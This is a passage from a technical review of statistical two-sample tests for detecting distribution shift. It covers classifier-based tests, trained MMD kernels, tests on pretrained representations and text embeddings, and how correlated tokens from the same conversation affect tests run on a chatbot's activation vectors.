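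Without that assumption, quadratic features are far less efficient. Suppose a classifier uses every product and weights each one by the difference between its averages in the two training samples. The useful product gets a weight of about 0.8, but the other 8 million get small random weights whose combined effect is much larger. Even with 28,000 training points per sample, this classifier would be correct only about 50.5% of the time. It would need about 56,000 points per sample in total for 80% power, which is still far fewer than MMD needs.

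Decision trees have a different problem, because they split the data on one feature at a time, choosing the split that best separates the labels. If the shift preserves the marginals, no first split separates the labels, so the first split is random. A split on feature 2 becomes useful only after a split on feature 1, or the other way round. A random forest combines many trees and usually picks each split from a random subset of the features, often √d of them, which is 64 out of 4,096. The chance that the first split uses one of the two features is 1 in 2,048, and the chance that the other is then among the candidates for the next split in a given branch is 1 in 64, for a combined chance of about 1 in 131,000. Deeper splits offer further chances, but they have fewer data points.

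This search is easy in five dimensions. Hediger and colleagues tested almost the same example, with five independent normal features, two of which acquired a correlation of 0.8. With 300 points in each sample, their random forest detected the change with a p-value of 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. It also identified the right two features by comparing each feature's contribution to the splits with the largest contribution of any feature in each shuffle. When every pair acquired a correlation of 0.4 instead, the test still detected the change, but no single feature stood out.

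In their larger simulations, the forest did best when the marginals changed. When 20 of 200 features changed from a normal distribution to a binomial one with the same mean and variance, the forest reached almost 40% power, while the kernel tests stayed near 5%. For changes in dependence, plain MMD was usually stronger. MMD with the median heuristic clearly outperformed the forest when all pairs among 60 features gained the same small correlation, but the two were about equal when only four correlations among ten features changed. Hediger and colleagues therefore recommend forests for differences in the marginals and suggest that kernel tests may be preferable for changes in dependence. None of these examples changed the dependence between just one pair among thousands of features, a case where MMD also does badly.

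A neural network can learn products of features without a list of them, but it starts with a much weaker signal than a scan of correlations. A hidden unit with a ReLU activation, which lets positive inputs through and blocks negative ones, starts with random weights. In the first training step, the correlation between features 1 and 2 changes the unit's weight on feature 1 in proportion to its weight on feature 2, which is typically about 1/64. That change reaches one standard error of its random variation only with about 40,000 points per sample. This figure is not a minimum requirement, because a wide network combines the signal from many units and later steps can amplify a small early gain.

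### What accuracy gives up

A classifier-based test can detect a difference between two samples with only a constant factor more data than the best possible test, even as dimension grows. This is surprising because learning to classify individual points seems harder than deciding whether two samples differ. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) showed this in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* for normal distributions that differ only in their means and have a known covariance matrix. Their test used half the data to train an LDA classifier and the other half to test it.

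Their power formula implies a factor of about 2.5 for weak shifts, but it uses twice the correct variance for the held-out accuracy. With the correct variance, the factor is √π, or about 1.8. Splitting the data in half accounts for a factor of 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.25 comes from counting only whether each answer is right, which ignores the classifier's confidence.

Using the classifier's scores avoids the second loss. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018), an early example of this approach, builds a statistic from LDA's estimated probabilities. It proves that, for a fixed number of features, this statistic has the same power in large samples as Hotelling's test, the classical multivariate test for a difference in means. In its simulations, tests based on LDA's accuracy had less power. Accuracy also has the disadvantage that it can take only a limited number of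 values, as *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) points out. With 40 held-out points, for example, a test at level 0.05 has to require at least 26 correct answers, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Requiring 25 would raise it to 7.7%.

In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) use the average log-odds that the classifier assigns to the points of one sample. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, this would equal the average log density ratio, the most powerful statistic for distinguishing two known distributions. In one experiment, they drew 100 points per sample from normal distributions with 100 features. The means and variances were equal, but every covariance was 0.01 in one distribution and 0.21 in the other. Their statistic had the highest power of the five tests when they used a support vector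 machine, which can draw curved boundaries with a kernel. The choice of classifier affected power as much as the choice of statistic. With a random forest, their statistic did best on several other problems, including one in which the distribution of a single feature changed shape.

Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) proved in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* that accuracy tests can be optimal or nearly optimal for several broad classes of distributions. They had expected to find that using only right-or-wrong answers always wastes information. They use the minimax standard, which compares tests by their worst-case performance within a class, and they ignore constant factors. For distributions over a finite list of symbols, an optimal classifier counts each symbol in the first half of the data and assigns it to the sample in which it was more common.

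A test can be optimal in this sense and still be impractical in high dimension. For densities whose values change at a limited rate, the required number of points grows as (1/ε)^(2 + d/2), where d is the number of features and ε is the smallest difference between the distributions that the test must detect. With 4,096 features, the exponent is 2,050, which makes even the best test for such a broad class useless. A practical test therefore has to assume something more specific about the shift. The proofs also use classifiers designed for each class of distributions, so they don't guarantee that an ordinary neural network will do as well.

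Gerber and colleagues also show that the most accurate classifier is not always the best for testing. Suppose one classifier flags 50.5% of the window and 49.5% of the reference sample, while another flags 2% and 1%. Both have an accuracy of 50.5%. But a test that compares the flagged shares needs about 31,000 points per sample to detect the difference with the first classifier and only about 1,800 with the second, because a share near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near half. Gerber and colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier for test power instead of accuracy.

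Unequal sample sizes create a related problem. With 100,000 reference points and a window of 1,000, a classifier can get 99% accuracy by labeling everything "reference". In the correlated-pair example, the best classifier for that mixture would assign a point to the window only if the density ratio exceeded 100, which happens for only about 1 in 1,000 points from the window. Hediger and colleagues prove that for some shifts, a test based on such a classifier remains unreliable even with unlimited data. They correct this by lowering the cutoff for assigning a point to the window from 50% to the window's share of the training data, here about 1%, and by averaging the error rates of the two samples with equal weight.

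### Training a kernel for power

The same idea works for MMD. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, train the kernel to give the test as much power as possible. For samples of n points each, the power is approximately

Φ(√n × MMD²/σ − r/(√n × σ)),

where σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies when the distributions differ, and r is the rejection threshold for n times that estimate. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio

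J = MMD²/σ.

Training a kernel to maximize MMD² alone would not work. Multiplying a kernel by 10 makes MMD² 10 times as large but has no effect on the test, because the noise grows by the same factor.

The criterion can select the bandwidth of an ordinary Gaussian kernel, but Liu and colleagues mainly use it to train a deep kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network that maps each data point to features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original data. The small constant ε, which is unrelated to the accuracy margin above, keeps some of q in the mixture, so MMD is zero only when P = Q, even if the network has learned nothing useful.

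An ordinary Gaussian kernel measures similarity the same way in every region of the data, while a deep kernel can measure it differently in different regions. This helps when, for example, the data form several clusters and each shifts in a different direction.

Liu and colleagues split the data, train the network on one part to increase the estimated J, and then freeze the network. They compute MMD² on the held-out part and get the threshold by shuffling the held-out points between the two samples. Without the split, they would have to retrain the network for every shuffle.

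### Classifier tests as a special case

A classifier test turns out to be an MMD test with a particular kernel. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, with positive values meaning that it assigns the point to the first sample. Define k(x, y) as ¼ if both scores are positive and 0 otherwise. The average that MMD compares is then half the share of points with a positive score, so

MMD = ½ |P(f > 0) − Q(f > 0)| = |accuracy − ½|.

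If the kernel is f(x)f(y), where f is the classifier's score, MMD becomes the difference between the average scores in the two samples. This is the version of the classifier test that takes confidence into account.

A classifier test fixes its whole decision rule during training, whereas a deep kernel test fixes only the representation φ. The MMD calculation then finds the function of those features that best separates the held-out samples. The shuffles account for this adaptation to the held-out data.

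Liu and colleagues also prove that with enough training data, maximizing the estimated J leads to the best kernel in the family, provided there is a single best one and the optimization succeeds. However, their error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and a network can have hundreds of thousands. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in the limit, but not how much data a given problem requires.

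Their theory also suggests how to split the data. With N points in total, a bound on the power is highest when the number of training points is proportional to (N√(log N))^(3/4). If the unknown constant is taken to be 1, this is about 2,300 points out of 10,000, or 85,000 out of a million. The share used for training should therefore fall as the dataset grows.

In the correlated-pair example, a kernel that used only features 1 and 2 would need about 80 held-out points per sample. But training would have to find those two features, as it would for a classifier, and it would start from a kernel that is barely sensitive to them.

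### Experiments with trained kernels

One of Liu and colleagues' artificial problems is a harder version of the correlated pair. Under P, the data form two equally common normal clusters, one centered at 0 and the other at 0.5 in every feature. Under Q, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 within the first cluster and −0.5 within the second. Every marginal stays the same, and the two correlations cancel out, leaving the overall covariance matrix unchanged, so a scan of correlations would miss the shift.

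To detect the shift, a test has to combine features 1 and 2 with information from all the features together about which cluster a point belongs to. With ten features, the best guess about which cluster a point from P belongs to is right about 79% of the time.

The researchers first varied the sample size with ten features, then the number of features with a sample size of 4,000. The deep kernel generally had the highest power in both series. With ten features, its advantage over all five competing methods was statistically significant.

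They also tested which part of the method was responsible, using the same network architecture throughout. The table gives the power for ten features and a sample size of 4,000. "Trained as a classifier" means trained to minimize cross-entropy, and "trained for power" means trained to maximize J.

| Statistic on the held-out data | Trained as a classifier | Trained for power |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.2% | not tested |
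| Difference in average scores | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Deep kernel | 30.2% | 65.9% |

A deep kernel built on a network trained as a classifier did worse than the classifier test itself, but training the kernel to maximize test power more than doubled its detection rate. Accuracy has no entry in the last column because it changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize directly.

Even the best method missed a third of these shifts, although the data had only ten features and the method had more data than a real split would provide. The training set was as large as each test set, so the method used twice the stated sample size. The researchers also used a separate validation set of that size to choose settings such as the learning rate. These results give little reason to expect a network to find one altered pair among 4,096 features from a few thousand points.

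The deep kernel did much better on images. In one experiment, the researchers compared real handwritten digits from MNIST with digits produced by a generative network. In another, they compared the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection meant to resemble them. Image classifiers are less accurate on the newer set, but an accuracy test by its creators had not found a significant difference between the two sets of images. Here is how often each test detected a difference:

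| Test | MNIST, 200 images per sample | MNIST, 400 images per sample | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 19.3% | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| Difference in average scores | 23.4% | 70.6% | 52.9% |
| Gaussian kernel, trained bandwidth | 18.8% | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| Deep kernel | 55.5% | 99.6% | 74.4% |

For CIFAR-10.1, each method trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on another 1,031. The Gaussian kernel did worst in every column, although its bandwidth was trained for power, which suggests that adjusting a single length scale is not enough for images. A neural network suited to images can learn shapes and textures. A difference in these probably affects many pixels at once, which makes it easier to learn than a change in one unknown pair.

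The deep kernel had a smaller advantage on low-dimensional data. On a physics dataset with four features, its power averaged 57.9% across six sample sizes, compared with 56.4% for the Gaussian kernel with a trained bandwidth and 49.7% for the accuracy test.

### Avoiding the data split

Splitting the data into training and test sets is wasteful because each point is used for only one of the two. A random forest can use every point for both. Each tree trains on a random sample of the points, drawn with replacement, so a given point is missing from the samples of about a third of the trees. Those trees can classify the point as if it were held out.

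The resulting "out-of-bag" error no longer follows a binomial distribution, because the predictions depend on overlapping data. Hediger and colleagues therefore shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and train a new forest after each shuffle. In one of their examples, with two features, four clusters and 300 points per sample, the out-of-bag test had 30.6% power, compared with 20.4% for the test that used a train-test split. It also takes more computation, since 100 shuffles require 100 additional forests.

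Retraining after every shuffle also makes it valid to score a classifier on its own training data. The classifier overfits, but it overfits the shuffled labels too, so the threshold rises. Cai and colleagues use this approach for their log-odds statistic, with 200 shuffles. Retraining is practical for small classifiers but much less so for large neural networks. Ramdas and colleagues prefer retraining even when the classifier is scored on held-out data, because it tests whether any useful classifier can be learned from the data, not just whether one particular classifier beats chance. They expect retraining and keeping the classifier fixed to differ little in large samples.

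Cross-fitting needs far less computation. It divides the data into several parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others, so every point is held out once. The scores are not independent, however, because the training sets overlap. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes a cross-fitted test that compares the ranks of the scores in the two samples. The test is valid if the training procedure is stable, which broadly means that changing one training point has little effect on the classifier. Stability is plausible for heavily regularized models but more doubtful for a search over millions of pairs, where one data point can change which pair looks best.

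Most new methods still split the data. *DUAL* (2025) trains several different kernels jointly and combines their results, accounting for the covariance between them. With only one kernel, its objective is the square of Liu and colleagues' ratio J. Splitting leaves fewer points for the test, but *DUAL* argues that better kernels can more than make up for the loss.

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) also splits the data, but uses the training part to fit a separate generative model to each sample. It derives the test's scoring function from the two models, without training anything to tell the samples apart. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) likewise builds its statistic from a generative model. The classifier tests in its comparison train on half of each sample and test on the other half.

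## Tests on pretrained representations, and experiments comparing the methods

Classifier tests and trained kernels use some of the window's data to learn which features matter, which leaves less for the test itself. An operator can avoid this by using a network already trained for another task. They run the reference sample and the window through the network and apply a two-sample test to the resulting representations, which might be ten class probabilities or a few hundred internal features. The network isn't retrained on the window, so every data point can go into the test.

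The reference sample should not include data that the network trained on. Networks tend to give more confident answers on their training data, so the outputs would differ between the samples even without a shift.

### Black box shift detection

The outputs of an ordinary classifier are enough to detect label shift, in which classes become more or less common while the members of each class look the same as before. During a pneumonia outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but an X-ray of a patient with pneumonia looks no different. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proposed comparing the classifier's predictions on the two samples, a method called black box shift detection.

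Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the probability that the classifier answers i when the true class is j. Under label shift, C stays the same because it depends only on what each class looks like. Therefore

change in the shares of predicted classes = C × change in the shares of true classes.

If C is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of labels does. The proof also requires every class in the window to occur in the reference distribution.

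Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 1% to 5%, the share flagged rises from 10.7% to 13.5%. An analyst can calculate the new share with pneumonia from the share flagged, since (13.5% − 10%)/(80% − 10%) = 5%. With two classes, the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible unless the classifier flags patients with and without pneumonia at the same rate.

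An inaccurate classifier therefore still works, but it needs more data. Detecting this rise with 80% power would take about 280 patients per sample using true diagnoses, about 510 using a classifier that flags 95% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones, and about 2,100 using the classifier above. The calculation does not use the number of pixels in an X-ray.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from one sample. They ran KS tests on the outputs of a small network they had trained for five passes through the data. With half of the fives removed, these tests had more power than a kernel test on the raw images and almost as much as a test that used the true labels. Training the network longer increased their power further.

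### What a representation can reveal and hide

Outside label shift, only one direction of this guarantee holds. If P = Q, the outputs of any fixed representation have the same distribution for both samples. But if P ≠ Q, a representation that gives different inputs the same output can hide the difference. For example, a representation that keeps only the absolute value of each feature cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.8 between two standard normal features from one of −0.8.

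A fixed mapping, such as a network, cannot increase the KL divergence between P and Q, which is 0.51 for the correlated pair. But a representation can still greatly increase a test's power, because power also depends on whether the difference takes a form the test can detect.

Suppose one of 4,096 features in a representation is the product of inputs 1 and 2. The product is negative half the time when the inputs are independent, but 20% of the time when their correlation is 0.8. The change in dependence between the two inputs therefore changes the marginal distribution of this feature. Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on all 4,096 features would probably detect that change with about 130 points per sample.

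The same approach works for the parity constraint on three normal inputs. The product of the three inputs is negative half the time before the shift and never afterwards, so a test that uses this product as a feature needs only about 50 points per sample, compared with the 29 billion that the kernel test needed on the original features.

These examples assume that the network computes the right product. But a network learns features that help with its training task, and the product of two arbitrary inputs out of 4,096 would help with few tasks. Images are a more favorable case because networks trained on them typically contain edge detectors, which compare neighboring pixels. A blur that barely changes any pixel's histogram can therefore clearly change the histogram of an edge detector's output.

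Per-feature tests on a representation still miss any shift that leaves the marginal distribution of every output unchanged.

### A comparison on images

Rabanser and colleagues compared many combinations of representation and test on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and on the color photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values each. They simulated ten types of shift:

- random noise at three strengths
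- rotating, moving and zooming the images, also at three strengths
- small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier
- removing images of one class, called a knock-out
- medium image changes combined with a knock-out
- medium image changes in a sample that contained only the class 0

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers repeated every experiment on five random splits of the data, using 10 to 10,000 images from the shifted set and a significance level of 0.05. They ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because the computation it requires grows quickly with sample size.

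The representations included principal components, random projections and the outputs of autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. All of these had 32 features. One autoencoder was untrained and had random weights. The researchers also used the ten class probabilities from an image classifier. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, for a selection of the methods.

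| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS, principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| KS, untrained autoencoder | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| KS, class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
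| MMD, class probabilities | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Chi-squared, predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on class probabilities did best overall, although most of the shifts were not label shifts. Replacing the probabilities with the predicted class alone, a coarser representation, lowered detection at 1,000 images from 70% to 46%. The classifier two-sample test did badly with few images, as expected of a method that trains on half of them, but it improved steadily with more data.

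The averages conceal large differences between shifts. The next table compares the best representation for each test at 1,000 images.

| Shift | KS, class probabilities | MMD, untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 23% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 87% | 100% |
| Small image changes | 70% | 63% |
| Medium image changes | 90% | 70% |
| Large image changes | 97% | 87% |
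| Adversarial changes | 83% | 40% |
| Knock-out | 40% | 30% |
| Medium image changes and knock-out | 100% | 87% |
| Only class 0, with medium image changes | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 runs (two datasets, three shares of affected images and five splits), so small differences mean little.

A knock-out is a pure label shift, the case in which black box detection is exact, yet KS detected only 40% of knock-outs because of sample size. If both samples contain 1,000 images, the Bonferroni threshold for ten outputs is a gap of about 0.077. Removing the whole class, a tenth of the data, produces a gap of about 0.10 in that class's probability. Removing half of the class produces a gap of 0.047, and removing a tenth of the class produces a gap of 0.009. Only the complete removals, a third of the cases, should therefore be detectable. With 10,000 images, the threshold falls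 to 0.024 and two-thirds should be detectable, close to the measured rate of 70%.

### Why the per-feature tests did so well

The choice of shifts explains much of the per-feature tests' success. Noise widens each pixel's distribution, and moving or rotating an image changes how bright particular pixels tend to be. Knocking out a class changes how often the classifier gives that class a high probability. These shifts all change marginals, which per-feature tests can detect.

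The content of the features probably matters more than their number. Bonferroni-corrected KS tests on ten features need only 40 to 50% fewer points than tests on 784 or 3,072 features to detect the same gap. At 1,000 images, KS did no better on 32 principal components than on raw pixels.

MMD was also at a disadvantage because it used a single kernel with the median heuristic. On class probabilities, it detected 50% of shifts with 1,000 images, while KS detected 70% on the same ten features. The experiment did not test why, but a likely explanation is that MMD is less sensitive to small changes in probability. Most class probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the distance between two images depends mainly on whether the classifier puts them in the same class, and it barely changes if a probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so it can detect such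 a rise if it happens in many images.

None of the simulated shifts was designed to preserve the marginals, so the good results for KS are consistent with the fact that per-feature tests cannot detect shifts that leave every marginal unchanged. The adversarial images come closest to preserving the marginals, because they change each pixel only slightly. In the reproduction by Pullu and colleagues, tests on the raw pixels of 1,000 color photographs detected almost none of these adversarial shifts. KS on class probabilities detected 83% of them in the original experiments, which also included MNIST. Class probabilities are a natural place to look for adversarial images, since the attacker is trying to change the classifier's outputs. A shift in the dependence between features would not show up there if it did not affect those outputs.

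### Shifts that a classifier's outputs miss

A good classifier learns to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task, so its outputs may not change when something irrelevant does. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They changed how common a disease or other label was, the share of female patients, and the mix of scanners or image sources. They compared KS tests on a classifier's outputs with MMD on last-layer features from several networks, reduced to 32 principal components.

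KS tests on the outputs were clearly better at detecting changes in how common a label was, as the theory of label shift predicts. But they detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients, no more than the expected rate of false alarms. With 250 mammogram exams, they detected 25% of changes in the scanner mix, whereas MMD detected at least 80% with every network except one that had random weights.

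These results count against the suggestion by Rabanser and colleagues that a representation would rarely hide a shift unless an adversary designed it to. A change of scanner is an ordinary event, yet the classifier's outputs mostly hid it. Such a change may be harmless if the outputs stay accurate, but an operator who wants to detect it has to test other features.

The mammogram results also limit what can be concluded from the earlier comparison, in which the untrained autoencoder was the best representation for MMD. Strong noise and large rotations change so much of an image that the effect remains detectable after a random mapping. The differences between scanners are presumably subtler. Roschewitz and colleagues favor networks trained by self-supervision, which uses no labels and so does not teach the network to discard everything unrelated to one task.

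Operators can also use both kinds of features together. The researchers ran a KS test on each class probability and one MMD test on the self-supervised features, then applied a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. The mammogram classifier has four classes, so this gives five tests, each at level 0.01.

To identify the kind of shift, they estimate the new class shares from the classifier's outputs and resample the reference data to match. If the features then no longer differ, they attribute the shift to the class shares alone; otherwise, something about the images must have changed too.

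Each mammogram exam contains four images of the same patient, so the researchers shuffled whole exams in the permutation test. Shuffling single images would have treated images from the same exam as independent and could have raised the false-alarm rate.

### Comparisons of joint tests

*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* covers a much wider range of distributions, but only in two or five dimensions. It includes 50 two-sample problems with 200 points per sample, and sets the size of the change in each problem so that the best method has roughly 80–90% power. Some of the changes preserve every marginal, so the study is directly relevant to shifts in dependence. The table shows average power for some of the methods in two dimensions.

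| Test | Equal marginals | Unequal marginals |
|---|---|---|
| MMD with ten bandwidths | 92% | 88% |
| Aslan–Zech, based on logarithms of distances | 88% | 86% |
| Chi-squared on a 5 × 5 grid | 88% | 70% |
| Five nearest neighbors | 69% | 57% |
| KS on the joint cumulative distribution | 47% | 60% |

The KS test in the last row compares both features jointly. A per-feature KS test would have about 5% power in the middle column.

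MMD came first in both columns and was close to the best method in every problem with equal marginals. This fits the earlier calculation that MMD needs only about 80 points per sample for the correlated pair when there are no other features. In five dimensions, MMD still led with an average of 82%, followed by Aslan–Zech with 74%. These results are weak evidence about how the methods perform on data with 4,096 features.

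The study used the chi-squared test only in two dimensions because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with dimension. With five intervals per feature, the grid has 25 cells in two dimensions and 3,125 in five, far more than the 400 data points available.

Choosing a test by its average power can also be misleading. The Biswas–Ghosh test, which is based on distances between points, had an average power of only 28% in two dimensions. Yet it was in all of the smallest sets of tests that contained a good method for every two-dimensional problem in the study.

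The choice of bandwidth can matter even in low dimension. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* uses Blob, a two-dimensional problem whose data form many small clusters. The median distance between points mainly reflects the spacing of the clusters, so a test using the median heuristic can easily miss a change in their shape. With 270 points per sample, the paper's new test had 93% power, about 17 percentage points more than two methods that combine many kernels. Single-kernel tests reached 85% when the researchers chose the bandwidth using another 270 points per sample. Classifier tests did worse than the kernel tests that adapt their bandwidth.

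Computing time also limits these comparisons. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) split large samples into batches, compute a distance for each batch and apply a t-test to the results. This avoids both comparing all pairs of points and shuffling them. In one simulation with 100 features and 5,000 points per sample, they raised the correlation between every pair of features from 0 to 0.07. MMD missed fewer of these shifts when the batches were larger.

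Computing MMD² in batches and averaging the results lowers its signal-to-noise ratio, because the ratio grows in proportion to the number of points in a batch but only with the square root of the number of batches. Splitting 5,000 points into 50 batches of 100 therefore reduces the ratio by a factor of about seven. Batching makes sense when data are plentiful and computing time is limited, but it is a poor choice for a small window.

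### Using additional measurements

*A Semi-Supervised Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Lee, Shekhar and Kim, 2026) covers cases where an operator has few measurements of the quantity that matters but many related measurements that are easier to obtain. For example, a hospital might have detailed reports for some patients and scans for all of them. The method uses the easier measurements, called covariates, to reduce the random variation in a kernel test.

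The method begins by splitting the data. The first half determines a function f that tends to be high for one sample and low for the other, and the second half shows whether the average of f really differs. This much is an existing test called xMMD. The new step is to predict f(X) from the covariates V. Let g(V) be the prediction. With n full records and m further records that contain only covariates, the estimated average for one sample is

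(1/n) Σ [f(X_i) − g(V_i)] + (1/(n + m)) Σ g(V_i),

where the first sum runs over the full records and the second over all n + m records. The first term corrects the prediction's errors, and the second averages the prediction over much more data. If the covariates explain 75% of the variance of f and m is nine times n, the variance of the estimate falls to 0.25 + 0.75/10, or 32.5% of its former value. That is equivalent to having about three times as many full records. Covariates that explain nothing bring no gain.

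The covariates may have different distributions in the two samples even if X does not, so the researchers can't set the test's threshold by shuffling whole records between the samples. They take it from the normal distribution instead. In their simulations with no shift, the statistic closely followed that distribution in both 10 and 100 dimensions.

One experiment used written descriptions of birds, with photographs as the covariates. The task was to distinguish descriptions of two groups of birds, such as those that eat fish and those that live in wetlands.

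| Groups compared | MMD with shuffling | xMMD | With photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect eaters and forest birds | 95.7% | 83.7% | 98.9% |
| Fish eaters and wetland birds | 62.6% | 47.1% | 80.8% |
| Seed eaters and scrubland birds | 99.2% | 92.0% | 99.8% |

Splitting the data made xMMD weaker than ordinary MMD in all three comparisons, but using the photographs more than offset this loss. The advantage depends on the photographs and descriptions being closely related. Using the photographs also doesn't solve the problem of dimension, because the test still has to use the kernel to find a useful function f in the first half of the data.

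### Text embeddings

Most of these tests need numerical features, so text must first be converted into numbers, usually an embedding computed by a language model. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) used multilingual-e5-large to embed scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, then compared MMD, a test for differences in means, a test based on optimal transport between the samples, and two nearest-neighbor tests.

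Most of the tests reliably detected the difference with moderately large samples. Controlling the false-alarm rate was harder. The new test, ASK-NN, sets its threshold with a normal approximation, and on real embeddings its false-alarm rate could deviate from the chosen level. Shuffling the labels brought the rate close to 5% and kept the power high. The two kinds of text were so easy to separate that the experiment is little help in judging which test would be best for a subtle shift.

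Simulations in the same paper show a larger difference between the two nearest-neighbor tests. The older test counts the points in either sample that have a nearest neighbor from their own sample, while ASK-NN counts only those in the reference sample. With 250 points in each sample and up to 2,500 features, ASK-NN had the highest power when the window was more spread out than the reference, while the older test had almost no power.

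The older test fails because two effects cancel out. In high dimension, if the window is much more spread out than the reference, the nearest neighbor of almost every point is a reference point. All 250 reference points have a neighbor from their own sample and none of the window points do, so the total is 250, almost exactly the number expected when nothing has changed. ASK-NN also gives a count of 250, but its expected count is only about 125. By the same reasoning, ASK-NN would miss a window that is less spread out than the reference, because its count would fall towards zero and it raises an alarm only for high counts.

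*A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares texts by their entropy, a measure of how hard they are to predict, rather than by their embeddings. It estimates entropy by fitting language models to the texts. In simulations, a benchmark and a study of US crash reports, it controlled the false alarm rate and had more power than existing tests. But a test based only on entropy could miss a change of topic if the old and new texts are equally predictable.

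The *ASK-NN* experiments and the bird experiment include no per-feature test, so they do not show whether per-feature tests do as well on text as they did on images. An older study, *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), compares KS with MMD. It reports that KS detected drift at every level tested and performed "surprisingly well". But in its experiment with compressed word counts, the average p-value without any drift was 0.05 for KS and 0.00 for MMD, whereas a valid test should average about 0.5. Either the supposedly identical samples differed or the p-values were wrong, so the apparent success of both tests in that experiment is not good evidence of power.

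A researcher could easily set up a more informative experiment by embedding two samples of similar texts, then shuffling one feature's values among the texts in the second sample. This would preserve every feature's marginal distribution, so the experiment would show how many texts each joint test needs to detect a change in dependence among real embedding features.

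## Applying the tests to activations: dependence, uneven variance and cost

The earlier sample-size calculations assume independent data points and features with equal variances. Activation vectors meet neither assumption, because tokens from the same conversation resemble each other and a few features can vary far more than the rest. A busy chatbot also produces millions of activation vectors, so the amount of computation the tests need starts to matter.

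### Tokens from the same conversation

If an operator samples 500 tokens from one conversation about tax law, all 500 activation vectors reflect that topic and the user's language and writing style. They provide less information about the chatbot's overall traffic than vectors for 500 tokens from 500 different conversations would.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They measure it with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of a feature's variance that comes from differences between conversations. With b tokens from each conversation and an intraclass correlation of r, the variance of a feature's average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

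1 + (b − 1)r.

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 500 tokens per conversation and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, it is 50.9, so a million tokens from 2,000 conversations estimate the average only as precisely as about 20,000 independent tokens would. The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Each feature has its own intraclass correlation, which an operator can estimate from the reference sample.

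Taking 50 tokens from each of the 2,000 conversations gives 100,000 tokens, but these are equivalent to only about 17,000 independent tokens. Even unlimited tokens per conversation would be equivalent to only 20,000. To get a larger effective sample than that, the operator needs more conversations.

Dependence also invalidates a permutation test that shuffles individual tokens. Each shuffled group contains tokens from nearly every conversation, so the averages of the two groups barely differ. The real samples consist of whole conversations, and the difference between their averages varies about seven times as much. A two-sided test of one feature's average at level 0.05 would therefore raise a false alarm about 78% of the time. Even with a Bonferroni correction for 4,096 features, each feature would have a 54% chance of crossing the threshold when nothing had changed.

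The remedy is to shuffle whole conversations, keeping each conversation's tokens together. Roschewitz and colleagues did the same with the four images in each mammogram exam. The test is then valid for any statistic, including one that uses every token, as long as the conversations are exchangeable. If the same users keep returning, the operator should shuffle users instead.

Shuffling whole conversations also corrects for a bias in MMD. The usual estimator leaves out the similarity of each point with itself, but it includes pairs of tokens from the same conversation, which tend to be unusually similar. These pairs occur only within a sample, so they push the estimate above zero even without a shift. They stay within one sample after shuffling, so the threshold rises to match.

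Sometimes there is only one conversation. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the tokens of a prompt with the tokens of the model's answer, in order to detect answers that the documents in the prompt do not support. They use MMD with a procedure called the wild bootstrap, which leaves the tokens in order and gives each one a random weight:

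W_t = ρW_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) ε_t,

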